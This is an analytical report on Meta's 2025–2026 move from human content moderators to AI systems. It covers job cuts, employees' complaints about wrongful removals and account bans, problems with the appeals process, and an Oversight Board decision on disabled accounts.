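Contractors were the first to lose work. Meta has paid companies such as Accenture to supply moderators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta can reduce their number by letting contracts expire, without dismissing anyone itself.

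In August 2026 Israel reported that TikTok and Meta were dismissing hundreds of people in Ireland and Spain. TikTok alone planned to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, or 40% of its staff there, so the combined total doesn't show how many people Meta was dismissing.

Meta also laid off about 10% of its own employees in May 2026 (Klaric, 2026, in *The Pulse*) and moved thousands of others to new AI departments. According to Constantin, the people who left included some who had judged accounts and handled appeals. The 10% covers the whole company, so the share of reviewers who left could be much higher or lower.

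Meta had considered going further under a plan called Project OT, which would have cut many teams by as much as 60% and had AI agents do much of their work. Meta abandoned the most aggressive part when the technology didn't work well enough, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. The plan covered much more than moderation, but abandoning that part gives reason for caution about targets Meta set in the same months for replacing reviewers.

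In March, Meta said it planned to strengthen its internal team of specialists with deep knowledge of its rules, but in November employees told the Guardian that they were working in "skeleton teams". One said they had tried to contact colleagues about a problem and found that their teams no longer existed. Accounts differ on how much the teams had shrunk. Harrison Dupré writes that some had two-thirds or half of their former staff left, while bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some had lost half or two-thirds.

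### What employees say about errors

The employees told the Guardian that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often took down posts that broke no rules. Users then found it harder to get these mistakes corrected. One employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta had trouble reaching anybody who could help with a complicated case.

Insiders had made similar complaints to the Financial Times in June. One said that the models removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. Heise also reports that critics inside the company considered Meta's measures of the models' performance inadequate. Meta disputes this.

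These employees have seen the systems at work, but they have a stake in the outcome, and people notice mistakes more readily than correct decisions. Their account can't establish whether mistakes became more common, but it does identify posts in smaller languages and cases that depend on context as the areas where Meta's averages would be least informative.

The Guardian also cited figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The cases aren't a random sample, and more people may have reported takedowns as the group became better known. Other monitors had noticed more restrictions around political events in Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the United States.

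Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and that claims of politically motivated enforcement were "baseless". It cited the 13% and 10% figures and pointed out that users can appeal. None of this contradicts the employees' main complaint, because a model can make fewer mistakes on average and still handle particular languages badly, and an appeal helps only if somebody corrects the mistake.

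### Accounts disabled by mistake

The most serious complaints are about account bans. In the summer of 2025, many users reported that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation although they had posted nothing of the kind. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an AI-generated summary of news reports, puts the number of wrongful bans in the thousands. Meta acknowledged some errors but denied that the problem was widespread.

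Some of the cases are hard to explain as reasonable caution. *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (ABC7 News) reports that when Meta disabled the accounts of a children's gym in California, it also took down an Instagram account for the owner's dog. The bans continued into 2026. *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) reported four similar cases in Chicago in February, and some of those users had recovered their pages.

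In July 2026 the New York Times described several more cases. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers from their home in Portugal. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Notebookcheck reports that Meta never told them which post was the problem. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

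Roberts, the Meta spokesman, replied that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence against the new language models, and they don't support the idea that Meta's previous mix of classifiers and people worked well. The previous system banned an English teacher without identifying a post that broke the rules, and a language model could easily make fewer mistakes than that system did.

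No outsider knows how common such bans are. A petition against them had more than 36,000 signatures in August 2025, according to a BBC report quoted by Slashdot. It later passed 65,000, according to WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook*. But signatures don't measure an error rate. Oversight Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Most are presumably fake. If Meta disabled two billion accounts and was right 99.9% of the time, it would make two million mistakes.

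Hacking causes some wrongful bans. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York, and Meta then banned her over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the software may have classified the posts correctly while Meta blamed the wrong person. More accurate scoring of posts would not prevent that kind of mistake.

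Meta also had software failures in the same year. Klaric describes outages and a failure in Instagram's password reset, and Constantin reports that in May hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. Even if AI-written code contributed to some of these failures, they are not evidence about the accuracy of moderation, because none involved misjudging a post, although a stolen account can later lead to a wrongful ban.

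### Who decides the appeals?

Users mainly complain that Meta's software bans them and then rejects their appeals. Meta says people decide appeals against disabled accounts. Users and Meta could both be partly right if software filters the appeals first, or if reviewers have so little time that they mostly confirm the software's decisions. A quick rejection doesn't prove that software rejected the appeal, since a hurried reviewer can also do so quickly.

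Human review does not guarantee a correct decision either. In a 2025 case, the BBC understood that a human moderator had checked a man's ban and upheld it. Instagram restored his account weeks later and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him.

Several users recovered their accounts only after a journalist contacted Meta. Their appeals had failed to correct mistakes that the company recognised once somebody looked again. The wrongly rejected appeals would also have lowered the overturn rate.

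In June 2026 the Oversight Board published *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, its first decision on a disabled account. It received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission. Many commenters said they had been unable to appeal, or that no human seemed to have been involved even in the appeal. The Board can't normally hear such complaints, because its authority covers posts rather than accounts.

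In the case itself, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta reviewed neither promptly. The journalist had to ask Meta employees she knew for help. After the first review that followed, Meta removed only a different post. It found the threats on a second review and disabled the account, which it had already restricted ten times. The Board agreed with the ban but pointed out that a victim without contacts at the company would have had no recourse.

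These events happened in 2025, before the March 2026 plan, so the Board's criticism applies to the older system. The Board asked platforms to give users detailed reasons for a ban, tell them what part automation played, let them explain themselves in writing and prioritise human review in "edge cases". McConnell credited Meta with already addressing some of the problems through its AI support assistant, which can explain why a post was removed and how to appeal. Meta welcomed the decision and said it would review the recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.
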